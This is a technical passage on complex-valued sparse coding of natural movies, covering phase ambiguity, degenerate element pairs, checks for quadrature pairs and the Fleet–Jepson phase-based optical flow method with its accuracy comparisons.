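Each new data set needs its own sparsity weight. Olshausen and colleagues chose the weight for their real-valued dictionary of 100 elements by aiming for a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels, or a squared error of about 8 per cent of the signal's power. The same approach would work for a complex dictionary, though neither paper gives a target ratio for one.

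### Phases with no common zero

Cadieu and Olshausen trained the model several times, got qualitatively similar results each time, and describe no failed runs. Most of the problems below are therefore deductions from the equations, and only a few have experimental evidence.

The first affects even a perfectly trained dictionary. Add an angle $\theta$ to every phase of one element, and replace its parts with

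$$\cos\theta\,A^R-\sin\theta\,A^I\quad\text{and}\quad\sin\theta\,A^R+\cos\theta\,A^I$$

Shifting a basis function's phase by a constant, and its coefficient's phase to compensate, doesn't change the reconstruction or the amplitudes, so the cost stays the same. Reversing the signs of the basis function's imaginary part and the coefficient's phase also leaves the cost unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine where phase is zero or in which direction it increases.

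Phase 0 may correspond to a bright bar in one run, with rising phase for movement to the right, and to an edge in another, with rising phase for movement to the left. Two elements in the same dictionary can also differ in this way, so averaging their phases would be meaningless, and averaging their phase advances could cancel a real motion. Choosing a convention after training solves this, for example by rotating each element's phase until its real part is the symmetric bar, then fixing the sign so that rising phase means movement in a stated direction.

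The same freedom complicates comparisons between runs, since two equivalent elements can look different when their parts are plotted side by side. For complex elements $A$ and $B$, a suitable measure of similarity is the larger of

$$\frac{\left|\sum_x A(x)B^*(x)\right|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\left|\sum_x A(x)B(x)\right|}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

where the star denotes the complex conjugate and $\|A\|$ is the square root of $\sum_x|A(x)|^2$. The first expression equals 1 if the elements differ only in their zero of phase. The second equals 1 if they also run in opposite directions.

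### Phase at low amplitude

An element with zero amplitude has no phase, but a program still stores a number for the phase. In a plot, these numbers look like random or frozen phases between periods of activity. Olshausen and colleagues avoided this by displaying phase only when the amplitude was significant.

Phases at low amplitudes are unreliable too. In the worked example, a noise component of size 1 at right angles to the projection would turn the phase by 11 degrees. With a projection of length 1.5, which leaves an amplitude of 0.5, the same noise would turn it by 34 degrees. Excluding only exact zeros therefore isn't enough, and a sensible amplitude threshold depends on the noise level.

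The optimiser can also get stuck at zero amplitude. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda_s a$, so a negative amplitude would lower the objective function, and the program has to prevent this. Suppose it resets negative amplitudes to zero. The phase then stops changing, because its gradient contains the factor $a_i$. With the patch from the worked example, the amplitude can grow again only if the stored phase is within 78.5 degrees of the correct one. An element that started at zero amplitude with a random phase would stay off in 56 per cent of cases, leaving the objective function at 25 instead of 9.

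We can detect this by projecting the residual onto the plane of each inactive element. For an orthonormal pair, a projection longer than $\lambda_s\sigma^2/2$ means that the element should be on. The program can prevent the problem by making a negative amplitude positive and shifting its phase by half a turn, or by optimising the two weights $u=a\cos\phi$ and $v=a\sin\phi$ directly. Cadieu and Olshausen don't describe how they kept amplitudes from becoming negative.

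### Parts that become parallel or unequal

Nothing in the objective requires the two parts to be perpendicular or equally long. If they are both, turning the phase at constant amplitude moves the pattern around a circle. Otherwise, equal amplitudes trace an ellipse. For two unit-length parts whose inner product is $c$, the pattern has length

$$a\sqrt{1+c\sin2\phi}$$

With $c=0.6$, this length varies between 0.63 and 1.26 times the amplitude, so the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide. The amplitude would then have to double and halve twice per turn to represent an edge of constant contrast that moves steadily. At $c=1$, the parts are identical and the ellipse becomes a line, so the pattern no longer moves.

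A part that has shrunk to nothing is the same fault with a different zero of phase. Rotating an element with two identical parts by 45 degrees puts the whole pattern into one part and leaves the other empty. Looking at the angle between the parts, or at their lengths, can therefore miss half of the cases. A measure that catches both is

$$q=\frac{\left|\sum_x A(x)^2\right|}{\sum_x |A(x)|^2}$$

where the numerator squares the complex numbers themselves and the denominator squares their absolute values. It is 0 for a circle and 1 for a line, and for two unit-length parts it equals the size of $c$. The test belongs in the coordinates used for training, because converting whitened elements back to pixels can turn a circle into an ellipse.

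The dictionary updates suggest how such pairs could arise. If an element is active only at phases near 0 and 180 degrees, $\sin\phi$ is close to zero, so its imaginary part hardly changes. The imaginary part may still look like its random starting pattern when the real part has become a clean stripe. If all phases are equally common, the updates change both parts alike. Data with two-peaked phase histograms, like those Laparra and colleagues found, could therefore pull an element towards an ellipse. The shape may then partly reflect the data, and more training wouldn't necessarily remove it. Cadieu and Olshausen's pairs were roughly in quadrature, so this wasn't a general problem in their experiment.

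### Local minima

With a fixed dictionary and no smoothness term, $E$ is convex in the weights $u$ and $v$ of all the elements, so every local minimum is also global. The trap at zero amplitude comes from describing the weights by amplitude and phase, and isn't a true minimum.

The smoothness term removes this guarantee because it isn't convex. Suppose the previous frame has weights (1, 0). Weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the current frame both have amplitude 1, so the smoothness penalty is zero for either. The point halfway between them has amplitude 0 and a penalty of $\lambda_t$, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

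Learning the dictionary together with the coefficients is non-convex in any case, as it is in ordinary sparse coding, and the outcome can depend on the random start. Similar results from several runs are some reassurance, but they don't show that any run found the best dictionary. Two symptoms are worth checking for:

- An unused element has zero amplitude in every clip. Both dictionary updates contain the amplitude, so it never changes and still looks like noise. One can replace it with a new random element or with a patch that the dictionary reconstructs badly.
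- Duplicate elements span almost the same plane, and their amplitudes rise and fall together. The similarity measure above identifies them.

The penalties do little to remove duplicate elements. The sparsity penalty is the same for an amplitude of 4 in one element as for amplitudes of 2 in two identical elements. The smoothness penalty is lower when the amplitude is split, since a jump from 0 to 4 adds 16 in one element but only 4 + 4 = 8 across two. However, a duplicate takes up a place in the dictionary, which raises the squared error on other patches.

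### Too much smoothing

A high smoothness weight first blurs the amplitudes in time. For an orthonormal pair with unit noise variance, and ignoring the sparsity penalty, each additional frame of distance multiplies a frame's influence on the amplitude by 0.38 when $\lambda_t=1$, 0.73 when $\lambda_t=10$ and 0.90 when $\lambda_t=100$. The blur therefore extends over roughly one, three and ten frames, respectively. Amplitudes then start to rise before an edge arrives and persist after it leaves, and the reconstruction is worst at those moments.

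At the extreme, an amplitude has to be nearly constant throughout a clip. Suppose an edge gives a projection of length 5 in 8 frames of an 80-frame clip and zero in the others, so the average length is 0.5. With the earlier penalty, which subtracts 1, the best constant amplitude is zero, so the element stays off for the whole clip even though it fits the edge perfectly.

Strong smoothing also affects which patterns emerge, and there is experimental evidence for this. In *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) trained pairs of filters so that the sum of each pair's squared outputs would change slowly and be sparse. They varied the relative weight of these two goals from slowness alone to sparseness alone.

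Training for slowness alone on photographs that shifted by up to 2 pixels per frame produced filters that were sine waves across the entire patch. The two filters in each pair were about a quarter cycle apart, so a pair can be in quadrature without being localised. On natural films, training for slowness alone gave very different filters from training for sparseness alone. Slowness worked against localisation because an edge crosses a small window quickly, whereas the strength of a patch-wide wave barely changes when the image shifts. In a complex dictionary, elements whose envelopes spread until they fill the patch would therefore be a warning sign that slowness is working against localisation.

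Lies and colleagues found a compromise at which the filters achieved slightly more than 80 per cent of the best possible score on both sparseness and slowness. They also concluded that sparseness mostly determined the shape of the localised filters in earlier studies with mixed objectives. Those filters would have changed relatively little without the slowness goal, but drastically without the sparseness goal. Their method computes filter outputs and doesn't reconstruct the image, so their mixing weights don't translate into values of $\lambda_t$. Their results do suggest setting the sparsity weight first, then raising $\lambda_t$ from a small value and stopping before the elements begin to spread.

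## Checking that each learned pair represents one changing feature

The two parts of a complex element can be unrelated and still be perpendicular and equally long, which gives an ellipse measure $q$ near zero. The random patterns at the start of training already have a $q$ of about 0.08, because two random vectors of length 1 in about 156 dimensions typically have an inner product of that size. Vertical stripes in one corner of a patch and horizontal stripes in another would also give a $q$ near zero. Further checks have to examine the element's shape and how its coefficient behaves on natural movies.

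### Envelope, phase map and spectrum

At each pixel, the values of the two parts form a complex number with its own length and angle:

$$A(x)=A^R(x)+jA^I(x)=m(x)\,e^{j\psi(x)}$$

The length $m(x)$ is the element's envelope, and the angle $\psi(x)$ is its phase map. Both are fixed after training, but the coefficient's phase $\phi$ changes from frame to frame. When the coefficient has amplitude 1 and phase $\phi$, the element adds the pattern $m(x)\cos(\psi(x)-\phi)$ to the image. If $\psi$ rises steadily across the element, this pattern is the sliding stripe pattern described earlier.

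Cadieu and Olshausen found this form in their trained elements. The envelope was localised and roughly Gaussian, and the phase increased smoothly perpendicular to the stripes.

A related check uses the two-dimensional Fourier transform. A single real-valued striped pattern has two peaks of equal power, at opposite spatial frequencies, but a quadrature pair has only one. Each of Cadieu and Olshausen's pairs had a single peak, and Olshausen and colleagues describe the spectra as one-sided.

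In practice, one-sidedness is a matter of degree. Let $R$ be the power of the weaker peak divided by the power of the stronger one. For an element with several stripes, a full turn of phase at constant amplitude makes the contrast vary by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\sqrt R}{1-\sqrt R}$$

If the parts are 60 degrees apart instead of 90, $R$ is only 0.07. A weaker peak of that size is easy to overlook in a plot, even though the contrast varies by a factor of 1.7. Both papers rely on plots, one showing two representative elements and the other a random 32 of the 400. Neither reports how many elements meet a numerical criterion.

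The table compares a quadrature pair with two faulty pairs and with the rotating edge detector described earlier, whose parts are the horizontal and vertical slopes of a Gaussian blob.

| Pair | Envelope | Phase map | Fourier spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes a quarter cycle apart | one smooth bump | steady rise across the stripes | one peak |
| Two copies of the same stripes | gaps where the pattern crosses zero | jumps of half a turn between stripes | two equal peaks |
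| Similar stripes in two separate places | two bumps, each with gaps | jumps of half a turn, with no overall rise | two peaks of equal power |
| Two slopes of a blob | ring with a hole in the middle | one full turn around the centre | ring, with equal power on opposite sides |

The two slopes of a blob represent one changing feature, a rotating edge, but they give $q=0$ and fail the spectrum check. This is because a one-sided spectrum is a sign of movement in one direction, not of phase in general. For other transformations, a better check is to hold the amplitude fixed, turn the phase through a full circle and look at the resulting patterns.

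These spatial checks need data with a spatial or temporal axis. The entries of a language-model activation have no meaningful order, so a phase map has no axis along which to rise, and a Fourier transform over the entries would depend on how they were arbitrarily numbered.

Cadieu and Olshausen also checked the dictionary as a whole by plotting each element's position, taken at the peak of its envelope, and its spatial frequency, taken at the peak of its spectrum. The points covered both the image patch and the frequency plane evenly. Separate plots can hide gaps, however. If all the fine patterns were in the left half of the patch and all the coarse ones in the right half, both plots could look even, although no element would represent fine detail on the right. A stricter check would be to plot position separately for each band of frequency and orientation.

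### Amplitude and phase on film

In natural movies, the amplitude of a good pair should change more slowly than its two weights, $u=a\cos\phi$ and $v=a\sin\phi$. The power spectra mentioned earlier are consistent with this, but training rewards slow amplitudes, so a useful control is to combine the $u$ of one element with the $v$ of another and recompute the amplitude. If these mismatched amplitudes change just as slowly, the slow amplitudes of the learned pairs are weak evidence that the weights belong together.

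The phase should follow a nearly straight line while an edge moves steadily. Seeing this requires unwrapping the phase, or adding whole turns so that it doesn't drop back to zero after 360 degrees. Olshausen and colleagues plotted the unwrapped phases of six coefficients over 50 frames, or two seconds at the 25 frames per second that Lies and colleagues give for van Hateren's films. With the first layer alone, the phases could be "rather erratic". They became much more regular when the second layer, which favours certain patterns of phase advance, also influenced them. Straight lines from the full model therefore come partly from that layer.

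Noise alone would cause some irregularity. In the earlier worked example, noise turned the phase by about 11 degrees at an amplitude of 4. If the noise is independent in each frame, the error in the phase advance is about 16 degrees. That is small for an edge that moves a quarter of a period (90 degrees) per frame, but larger than the advance itself for an edge that moves only 10 degrees per frame. A fair test would use the first layer alone on a photograph shifted at a known, constant speed, and fit a line only to frames with sizeable amplitude.

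Neither test can be applied directly to data without frames. The closest substitute is to compare examples that differ only in the variable of interest, such as shifted copies of one photograph or sentences that are identical except for the weekday. The phase should differ between the examples while the amplitude stays about the same. This test is harder to pass by accident than a test of reconstruction quality, because the training objective does not compare these examples with each other.

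### Sparse amplitudes without motion

Cadieu and Olshausen's objective rewards amplitudes that are both sparse and slow, so their experiment can't show which of the two produces the pairs. The sparsity penalty alone can favour pairs, even when the images are unrelated. Suppose edges of equal contrast appear at random positions within one period of a stripe pattern. With two separate elements, the average penalty is proportional to the average of $|\cos\phi|+|\sin\phi|$, which is $4/\pi\approx1.27$. With a shared amplitude, it is proportional to 1, which is about 21 per cent lower for the same reconstruction. This calculation doesn't depend on the order of the images. A large collection of photographs contains edges at every position, and that variety can substitute for movement.

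Lies and colleagues tested two extremes, sparseness alone and slowness alone, which shows the effect of each goal separately. Both methods apply 120 filters, grouped into 60 pairs, to patches of 11 by 11 pixels. The sparse method, independent subspace analysis, does not use the order of the frames but still learns localised pairs. The slow method, slow subspace analysis, learns the patch-wide waves described earlier.

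An experiment with artificial images explains why slowness leads to waves. Lies and colleagues shifted noise patches so that whatever left one side re-entered on the opposite side. Such a shift changes only the phases of the patch's Fourier components, so each pair of sine and cosine waves has a perfectly constant amplitude. The slow method recovered these waves with arbitrary precision from a random start. With ordinary shifts, unpredictable content enters at the border, so no filter pair can have a perfectly constant amplitude. Even then, training that started from Fourier pairs and used shifts of up to 2 pixels reduced the measure of change on held-out data by only about 6 per cent.

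The slow method also adapts to other transformations. On rotating patches it learned waves that run around the centre, and on patches that grew or shrank it learned stripes near the border. Rotating square patches also produced some pairs with no systematic structure, because the corners turn out of view and unpredictable content replaces them. These pairs disappeared with round patches. The method returns 60 pairs whether or not the data contain 60 two-dimensional features, so a pair in its output isn't evidence of such a feature.

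In a supplementary experiment, Lies and colleagues used slow feature analysis, which looks for slowly changing functions of the input. They gave it all products of pairs of image components without prescribing a group size. On average, the resulting units depended significantly on about 80 of the 100 available dimensions, while recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex depended on only a few. This is further evidence that slowness doesn't favour two-part features unless the model limits each feature to two parts.

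Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, used sparseness to determine the groups. They trained 120 filters on 20,000 patches from still images, together with a second set of weights that set how much each squared filter output contributed to each of 120 sums. Each sum initially contained one filter. After training, most of the 14,400 weights were near zero, and the filters that shared a sum had similar positions, orientations and frequencies but different phases.

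When Köster and Hyvärinen learned the filters first and froze them before learning the groups, the response of the most phase-invariant tenth of the sums still varied by 40 per cent as the phase changed. This variation almost disappeared when they trained both sets of weights together. An algorithm that learns single directions first and then searches for pairs among them may therefore get worse pairs than one that learns the pairs directly.

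Köster and Hyvärinen assumed that each sum adds squared outputs with non-negative weights. When they allowed negative weights and changed the nonlinear functions, the units behaved like products of two different stripe filters. Sparseness and still images are enough to produce phase-based groups only in a model that already adds squared outputs. Complex elements rely on the same assumption, as does the block-sparse method in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which uses the joint length of a block of coefficients as the block's activation and compares the block to a complex cell. The method draws on independent subspace analysis, so it does not need movie frames to group coefficients.

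### Phases that describe other changes

The model by Chuang and colleagues, which learned roughly quadrature pairs without motion cues, is closer to Cadieu and Olshausen's. Each unit has two sub-units, and a recurrent procedure, in which the units repeatedly influence one another, computes its amplitude and phase. The complex-valued analysis by Laparra and colleagues also found quadrature pairs in still images. Both results indicate that a shared, sparse amplitude can bring the right patterns together without motion in natural images.

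Chuang and colleagues don't report in their conference abstract how common the pairs for changes other than a local shift are, or which transformations they represent. Such pairs are to be expected when training without motion, because the penalty favors pairing any two patterns that often occur together in varying proportions. Successive movie frames show which patterns turn into each other, but still images show only that the mixtures occur, and a mixture need not be a stage in any physical change.

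Two unrelated features could even qualify as a pair if a common cause varied the strength of both, just as the noise of changing strength passed the test for circular symmetry. In data without motion, one therefore has to interpret each pair separately. One can collect examples at many phases and check that those at neighbouring phases are similar, and that their order makes sense all the way around the circle.

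Chuang and colleagues found that their units were more selective than the standard model of complex cells, despite being insensitive to phase, and that the phases of different units clearly depended on each other. Chuang and Olshausen describe local deformations of the image as coordinated phase shifts across units. Comparing phases across pairs therefore offers a check that examining one pair can't. If a pair combined unrelated patterns, there would be no reason to expect its phase to change together with those of its neighbours.

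### Speech rarely gives phase-invariant pairs

Sparse amplitudes don't produce such pairs in every kind of data. Młynarski's code for short intervals of speech had a sparse and independent prior on the amplitudes, but its elements rarely became phase-invariant, which would mean keeping the same amplitude when a tone began slightly earlier or later. They captured other aspects of the sound instead.

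He then added two priors on the dictionary, meaning preferences about the shape of the elements that training weighs against the quality of the reconstruction. They are easiest to understand by writing an element as $m(t)e^{j\psi(t)}$, where $t$ is time within the interval:

- Amplitude continuity favours an envelope $m(t)$ that changes smoothly over time.
- Phase continuity favours a phase map $\psi(t)$ that advances smoothly over time.

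If the envelope is smooth and the phase map rises at a steady rate, the real and imaginary parts are waves of the same frequency, a quarter cycle apart, so changing the coefficient's phase shifts the wave in time. Cadieu and Olshausen's smoothness penalty instead applies to how the coefficient's amplitude changes from frame to frame, and does not constrain the shape of the elements.

The priors produced elements whose phase represents a shift in time, and Młynarski found that these elements performed comparably to the unconstrained ones. This shows that speech can be described in terms of amplitude and phase with little loss in performance, but not that this description fits the data better. The envelope and phase-map checks are also not useful for such a dictionary, because training has imposed the properties they measure.

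Köster and Hyvärinen's results for speech look more favourable. They applied their two-layer model to 10,000 windows of speech, each 16 milliseconds long, and again found groups of filters with similar timing and frequency but different phases. Some groups had as few as three filters, considerably fewer than for images, and they suggest that this is because the dependencies between filters are weaker for speech. A shared amplitude would then save less too, and other ways of pairing the patterns could save about as much.

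The models also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. In Köster and Hyvärinen's model, groups can vary in size and share filters, and their members can have unequal weights, whereas a complex element has exactly two parts that belong to no other element. Speech may contain phase-invariant groups that don't divide neatly into pairs.

The speech results show that natural images can't be treated as the typical case for data without smooth motion. If a complex dictionary fails to learn a cyclic feature, the feature may still be present in a form that the pairs don't fit. If the dictionary learns one only after a prior for circular pairs is added, evidence for the feature has to come from a measurement that the prior doesn't determine, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs held-out data at equal sparsity, or whether the rest of the system uses the phase.

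### Fewer kinds of feature

Complex dictionaries have also been less varied than real-valued ones. Olshausen and colleagues trained real-valued dictionaries on photographs with 2.5, 5 and 10 times as many elements as independent dimensions, and set the share of active elements to 10, 5 or 1 per cent. Nearly all elements in the smallest dictionary, which had 100 elements for about 100 dimensions, were Gabor-like, with a frequency bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and an orientation bandwidth of about 40 degrees. With larger dictionaries or sparser codes, this single cluster split into long ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings.

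Blobs may suit corners and the ends of lines, while ridges may suit contours. Blobs and ridges each seemed to cover the patch fairly evenly, but the gratings appeared to leave gaps in frequency and orientation.

Olshausen and colleagues mention, without showing the data, that complex dictionaries trained on film stayed Gabor-like even at four times overcomplete. They suggest that the more varied features may be unable to represent image sequences smoothly. The comparison with real-valued dictionaries can't isolate the cause, because the two kinds differed in training data, smoothness penalty and the use of pairs. The largest real-valued dictionary was also more overcomplete than any complex one. Training complex elements on still images at the same size and sparsity would separate some of these explanations.

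The missing blobs could be due to each element having only one phase. A round spot can move both horizontally and vertically, but a single phase describes only one path. A pair could represent motion along only one direction, and the element would then stop being round. This doesn't explain the missing ridges. A long ridge changes visibly only when it moves across its length, so one phase is enough, and the ridge could have a partner a quarter cycle away.

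A dictionary made entirely of pairs may miss features that a more flexible one would find, even when every pair passes its checks. This risk is greater when many features in the data have no cyclic variants. A feature such as "this text is in French" needs only one direction, so the second part of a pair would either go unused or represent something unrelated. One remedy is to allow both one-part and two-part elements, and to keep a second part only where it improves the reconstruction of held-out data more than another one-part element would.

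## Estimating motion from phase

When an edge drifts through the window of a complex element, the element's phase advances, so the rate of advance should give the edge's speed. *Computation of component image velocity from local phase information* (Fleet and Jepson, 1990) uses this idea to measure optical flow, the velocity of the image pattern at each pixel. Its method uses fixed filters instead of a learned dictionary.

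A complex filter is a pair of patterns, usually in quadrature, that a program places over every pixel in turn. At each position, it multiplies both patterns with the image underneath and sums the products. The two sums form a complex output

$$R(x,t)=\rho(x,t)\,e^{j\phi(x,t)}$$

with amplitude $\rho$ and phase $\phi$. The filters are band-pass, meaning that they respond only to stripes within a limited range of widths. A dictionary element has a single phase in each frame, but a filter has one at every pixel, so its phase has a slope in space as well as in time.

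### Phase constancy

Suppose a pattern moves to the right at $v$ pixels per frame without changing shape. The filter's output moves with it, and so does any point at which the phase has a given value, such as 90 degrees. This is phase constancy. If $x(t)$ is the position of such a point, then $\phi(x(t),t)$ stays constant, and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\phi_x v+\phi_t=0,\qquad v=-\frac{\phi_t}{\phi_x}$$

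Here $\phi_x$ is the phase gradient, in radians per pixel, and $\phi_t$ is the change in phase per frame at a fixed pixel.

For stripes with a wavelength of 8 pixels, the phase gradient is 2π/8 = 0.785 radians per pixel. If the phase at one pixel changes by −0.39 radians per frame, the pattern is moving to the right at 0.39/0.785 = 0.5 pixels per frame. The change is negative because the pattern arriving at the pixel comes from the left, where the phase was lower. In the learned elements described earlier, phase rose with movement to the right. The signs differ only by convention, because that model multiplies each element by the conjugate of its coefficient.

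A program can compute both derivatives without handling the angle itself. Since $R_x=(\rho_x+j\rho\phi_x)e^{j\phi}$,

$$\phi_x=\frac{\mathrm{Im}(R^*R_x)}{|R|^2}$$

The same formula holds for $t$. The stored angle jumps by a full turn wherever it passes 180 degrees, but $R$ does not, so the derivative of $R$ is safe to use.

### Displacements beyond half a wavelength

A measured phase change can differ from the true one by any number of whole turns. With 8-pixel stripes, a change of −0.39 radians between two frames fits a movement of 0.5 or 8.5 pixels to the right, or 7.5 pixels to the left. Choosing the smallest movement gives the correct answer only for movements up to 4 pixels, half the wavelength. If a pattern jumps 5 pixels to the right, the phase changes by −3.93 radians, which is indistinguishable from +2.36, and the formula returns 3 pixels to the left. This error, called wrapping,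 is a form of aliasing, in which fast changes are mistaken for slow ones because the samples are too far apart.

Fleet and Jepson's *Stability of Phase Information* gives the same half-wavelength limit for matching the left and right views of a scene, where the shift between the two images replaces movement between frames. They point out that fine filters therefore need a control strategy, such as starting with coarse filters and passing their estimates to finer ones.

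In the 5-pixel example, a filter with a wavelength of 32 pixels has a limit of 16 pixels, so it gives the right answer. However, an error of 0.2 radians in its phase change shifts the estimate by about 1 pixel, compared with 0.25 pixels for the 8-pixel filter. This coarse estimate is still good enough to choose among the fine filter's candidates of −3, 5 and 13 pixels, and the chosen candidate is more precise than the coarse estimate. A large error in the coarse estimate would select the wrong candidate, and the fine filter could not correct it.

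### One component per filter

In two dimensions, the equation becomes

$$\phi_x v_x+\phi_y v_y+\phi_t=0$$

which is one constraint on two unknowns. For a pattern of vertical stripes, the phase gradient is horizontal, so $\phi_y=0$. The 8-pixel example then gives $v_x=0.5$ and leaves $v_y$ completely open, since sliding vertical stripes up or down doesn't change the image.

One filter therefore gives only the velocity component along its phase gradient:

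$$\mathbf{v}_n=-\frac{\phi_t\,\nabla\phi}{|\nabla\phi|^2}$$

The aperture problem is that a straight edge seen through a small window seems to move at right angles to itself, whatever its true direction. To find the full velocity, a method has to combine components with different directions.

### The Fleet and Jepson procedure

Barron, Fleet and Beauchemin (1994), in *Performance of Optical Flow Techniques*, reimplemented the method and describe it in enough detail to follow:

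1. Filter the film with a family of complex filters that extend over time as well as space, each tuned to a particular scale, orientation and speed.
2. Compute the phase derivatives of every filter's output with the identity above.
3. Convert them into component velocities.
4. Discard a component if the phase is unstable at that point or the amplitude is too low.
5. Gather the remaining components from each 5 by 5 pixel neighbourhood and fit a velocity to them by least squares. The model lets velocity vary linearly across the neighbourhood, as it does when a surface approaches or tilts.
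6. Keep the result only if the system of equations has a condition number below 10 and a residual error below 0.5. The condition number is high when the components all point in nearly the same direction, so this step rejects places where the aperture problem remains.

Different filters can yield several components at the same pixel, which helps when two motions overlap, as with a reflection in a window. The implementation used one scale, with a wavelength of 4.25 pixels in space and time, though a complete version would have three to five scales. Its filters covered 21 frames, so filtering centred on the current frame requires the ten frames after it, which is awkward for live video. In *Phase-Based Measurement of Optical Flow and Binocular Disparity*, Fleet mentions later work with recursive filters, which update a running result, as a step towards real-time use.

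### Why phase is steadier than amplitude

The procedure has the same form as older differential methods, which track constant brightness using $I_xv+I_t=0$, where $I$ is the brightness. This equation fails when the lighting changes. Suppose a stationary surface has a brightness of 100 at some pixel and a slope of 10 per pixel. If the light dims by 5 per cent, the brightness falls by 5, and the equation gives a movement of 0.5 pixels. The dimming multiplies the real and imaginary parts of a complex filter's output by 0.95, so the amplitude falls by 5 per cent and the phase doesn't change.

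Phase is exactly invariant only when the lighting changes by the same factor across the filter's window. Smooth shading comes close enough to this, particularly for fine filters, which have small windows, but the edge of a shadow alters the phase.

A motion estimate is also useful only if a small change of scale causes only a small error, because the image expands as well as moves when a camera approaches a surface. Fleet and Jepson tested this in their later paper by applying a range of filters, from fine to coarse, to the same one-dimensional signal. They plotted position horizontally and filter scale vertically, and drew contours of equal phase and of equal amplitude. Enlarging the signal slightly has the same effect as using a slightly finer filter, so a property unaffected by changes of scale has vertical contours. The phase contours were vertical except in isolated patches, whereas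 the amplitude contours ran in every direction.

For white noise as input, they also derived how far the phase should drift. Let $z$ be the inner product of two filters of unit length, tuned to slightly different scales. The response of the second filter equals $z$ times that of the first plus a remainder, which comes from the structure that only the second filter detects. The expected phase error is then at most about

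$$b=\frac{\sqrt{1-|z|^2}}{|z|}$$

For Gabor filters with a bandwidth of one octave, a 10 per cent change in scale gives an error of $b=0.22$ radians, or 3.4 per cent of a wavelength, which is about a quarter of a pixel for 8-pixel stripes. A 20 per cent change roughly doubles the error to 0.42 radians. Measurements on noise and on rows of pixels from natural images agreed closely with the predictions.

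Widening a filter's bandwidth makes $|z|$ fall more slowly with scale, so the phase is more stable. But it also shortens the filter in space, so the phase is close to linear over a shorter distance and large shifts are harder to match. The filter's shape also matters, since filters with an abrupt, box-shaped window drifted two to three times as much as comparable Gabor filters under small changes.

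### Phase singularities

The isolated patches surround phase singularities, points where the filter's output passes through zero. The phase is undefined there and changes erratically nearby.

This can happen when two waves interfere. Suppose a filter responds to a wave of length 8 pixels with amplitude 1 and to another of length 10 pixels with amplitude 0.9. Where the waves coincide, the output has amplitude 1.9 and a phase gradient of 0.71 radians per pixel, which lies between the gradients of the two waves. Where they oppose each other, the amplitude is 0.1 and the phase gradient is 2.2 radians per pixel, which corresponds to a wavelength of less than 3 pixels. If the second wave had amplitude 1.1 instead of 0.9, the gradient at that point would be −0.94, so a small change in contrast can reverse the sign of the phase gradient.

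In perfect translation, $\phi_t$ changes along with $\phi_x$, and their ratio still gives the true speed. Real scenes do not translate perfectly. If the first wave moves at 0.5 pixels per frame and the second at 0.55, the estimate is 0.52 where the waves are in phase and 0.37 where they are in opposite phase, which is below both true speeds.

Fleet and Jepson detect these places with the derivative of the output's logarithm, which combines the relative change in amplitude with the phase gradient:

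$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log R=\frac{\rho_x}{\rho}+j\phi_x$$

Away from singularities, the first term should be near zero and the second near the frequency $k$ to which the filter is tuned. The test accepts a point if

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log R-jk\right|\le\tau$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the width of the filter's frequency band and $\tau$ is normally 1.25. An 8-pixel filter with a bandwidth of one octave has $\sigma_k=0.26$. In the example with two waves, the left-hand side is about 0.3 where the waves coincide and 5.4 where they oppose each other, so the test keeps the first point and rejects the second. For film, the same test also includes the derivative in time.

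This test replaced one requirement of the original 1990 method, which accepted points only if the local frequency lay within the filter's band and the amplitude was high enough (Gautama and Van Hulle, 2002, *A Phase-Based Approach to the Estimation of the Optical Flow Field*). The test replaced the frequency requirement. When Fleet and Jepson left out the points it rejected, the phase error was generally less than half the predicted bound.

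### What the stability test misses

Noise in an empty part of the image can pass the stability test because its phase changes smoothly within a frame. That phase is unrelated to the phase in the next frame, so the method still needs an amplitude threshold. The threshold can't replace the stability test, because one high enough to remove every singular neighbourhood would also remove many points with stable phase.

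The phase is most reliable near edges and bars. An edge contains waves of many frequencies that align at its position, so adding or removing a few at the ends of the filter's band barely changes the combined phase. The amplitude also peaks there, because aligned waves reinforce one another.

Neither test was designed for surfaces that pass behind others or for highlights on shiny objects. In both cases, the second image contains something absent from the first, and no phase shift can describe the difference. Fleet and Jepson don't expect the stability test to detect these cases, and suggest comparing the matched regions directly.

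### Accuracy in the 1994 comparison

Barron and colleagues compared nine methods on films with known motion. They treated each velocity as a direction in space and time, $(v_x,v_y,1)$, and measured the angle between the true and estimated directions. At speeds near 1 pixel per frame, a 10 per cent error in velocity corresponds to an angle of about 2.5 degrees.

The first two test films below show a flat surface covered with a picture of trees, with the camera moving sideways in the first and forwards in the second. The third is a computer-generated flight through Yosemite. The Lucas-Kanade method fits a single velocity to the brightness equations in a small neighbourhood, and Horn-Schunck requires the velocity to vary smoothly over the whole image. Each table cell gives the average error and the share of pixels for which the method returned a velocity.

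| Film | Fleet-Jepson, $\tau=1.25$ | Lucas-Kanade | Horn-Schunck, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, sideways | 0.23°, 50% | 0.66°, 40% | 2.02°, 100% |
| Trees, forwards | 0.80°, 47% | 1.94°, 48% | 2.55°, 100% |
| Yosemite | 5.28°, 31% | 4.28°, 35% | 9.78°, 100% |

The Horn-Schunck column isn't directly comparable with the others because that method had no reliable way to leave out bad estimates. The other two columns cover similar shares of the image. In those columns, estimates from phase have less than half the error of estimates from brightness on the tree films, but a larger error on Yosemite.

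Barron and colleagues attribute the Yosemite result partly to the film. It has only 15 frames, so they had to shorten the filters and tune them to higher frequencies, close to the sampling limit. Parts of the film were also badly aliased, which affects narrow-band, high-frequency filters most. The horizon, where mountains hide the sky, added more errors. Loosening the stability threshold to 2.5 reduced the phase method's error to 4.63 degrees, because each fit then had more components. Without the sky, the error fell to 2.97 degrees, compared with 2.80 for Lucas-Kanade.

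They concluded that these two methods were the most reliable overall. Fleet co-authored both the comparison and the phase method, which is a reason for caution, but the team improved several rival methods and released its code and films. Gautama and Van Hulle cite a later comparison by Galvin and colleagues, on more complex films, that ranked Lucas-Kanade first but included no phase method. Both comparisons predate neural networks trained to estimate optical flow, so neither can be used to judge how phase methods compare with those networks.

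### Combining components into full velocity

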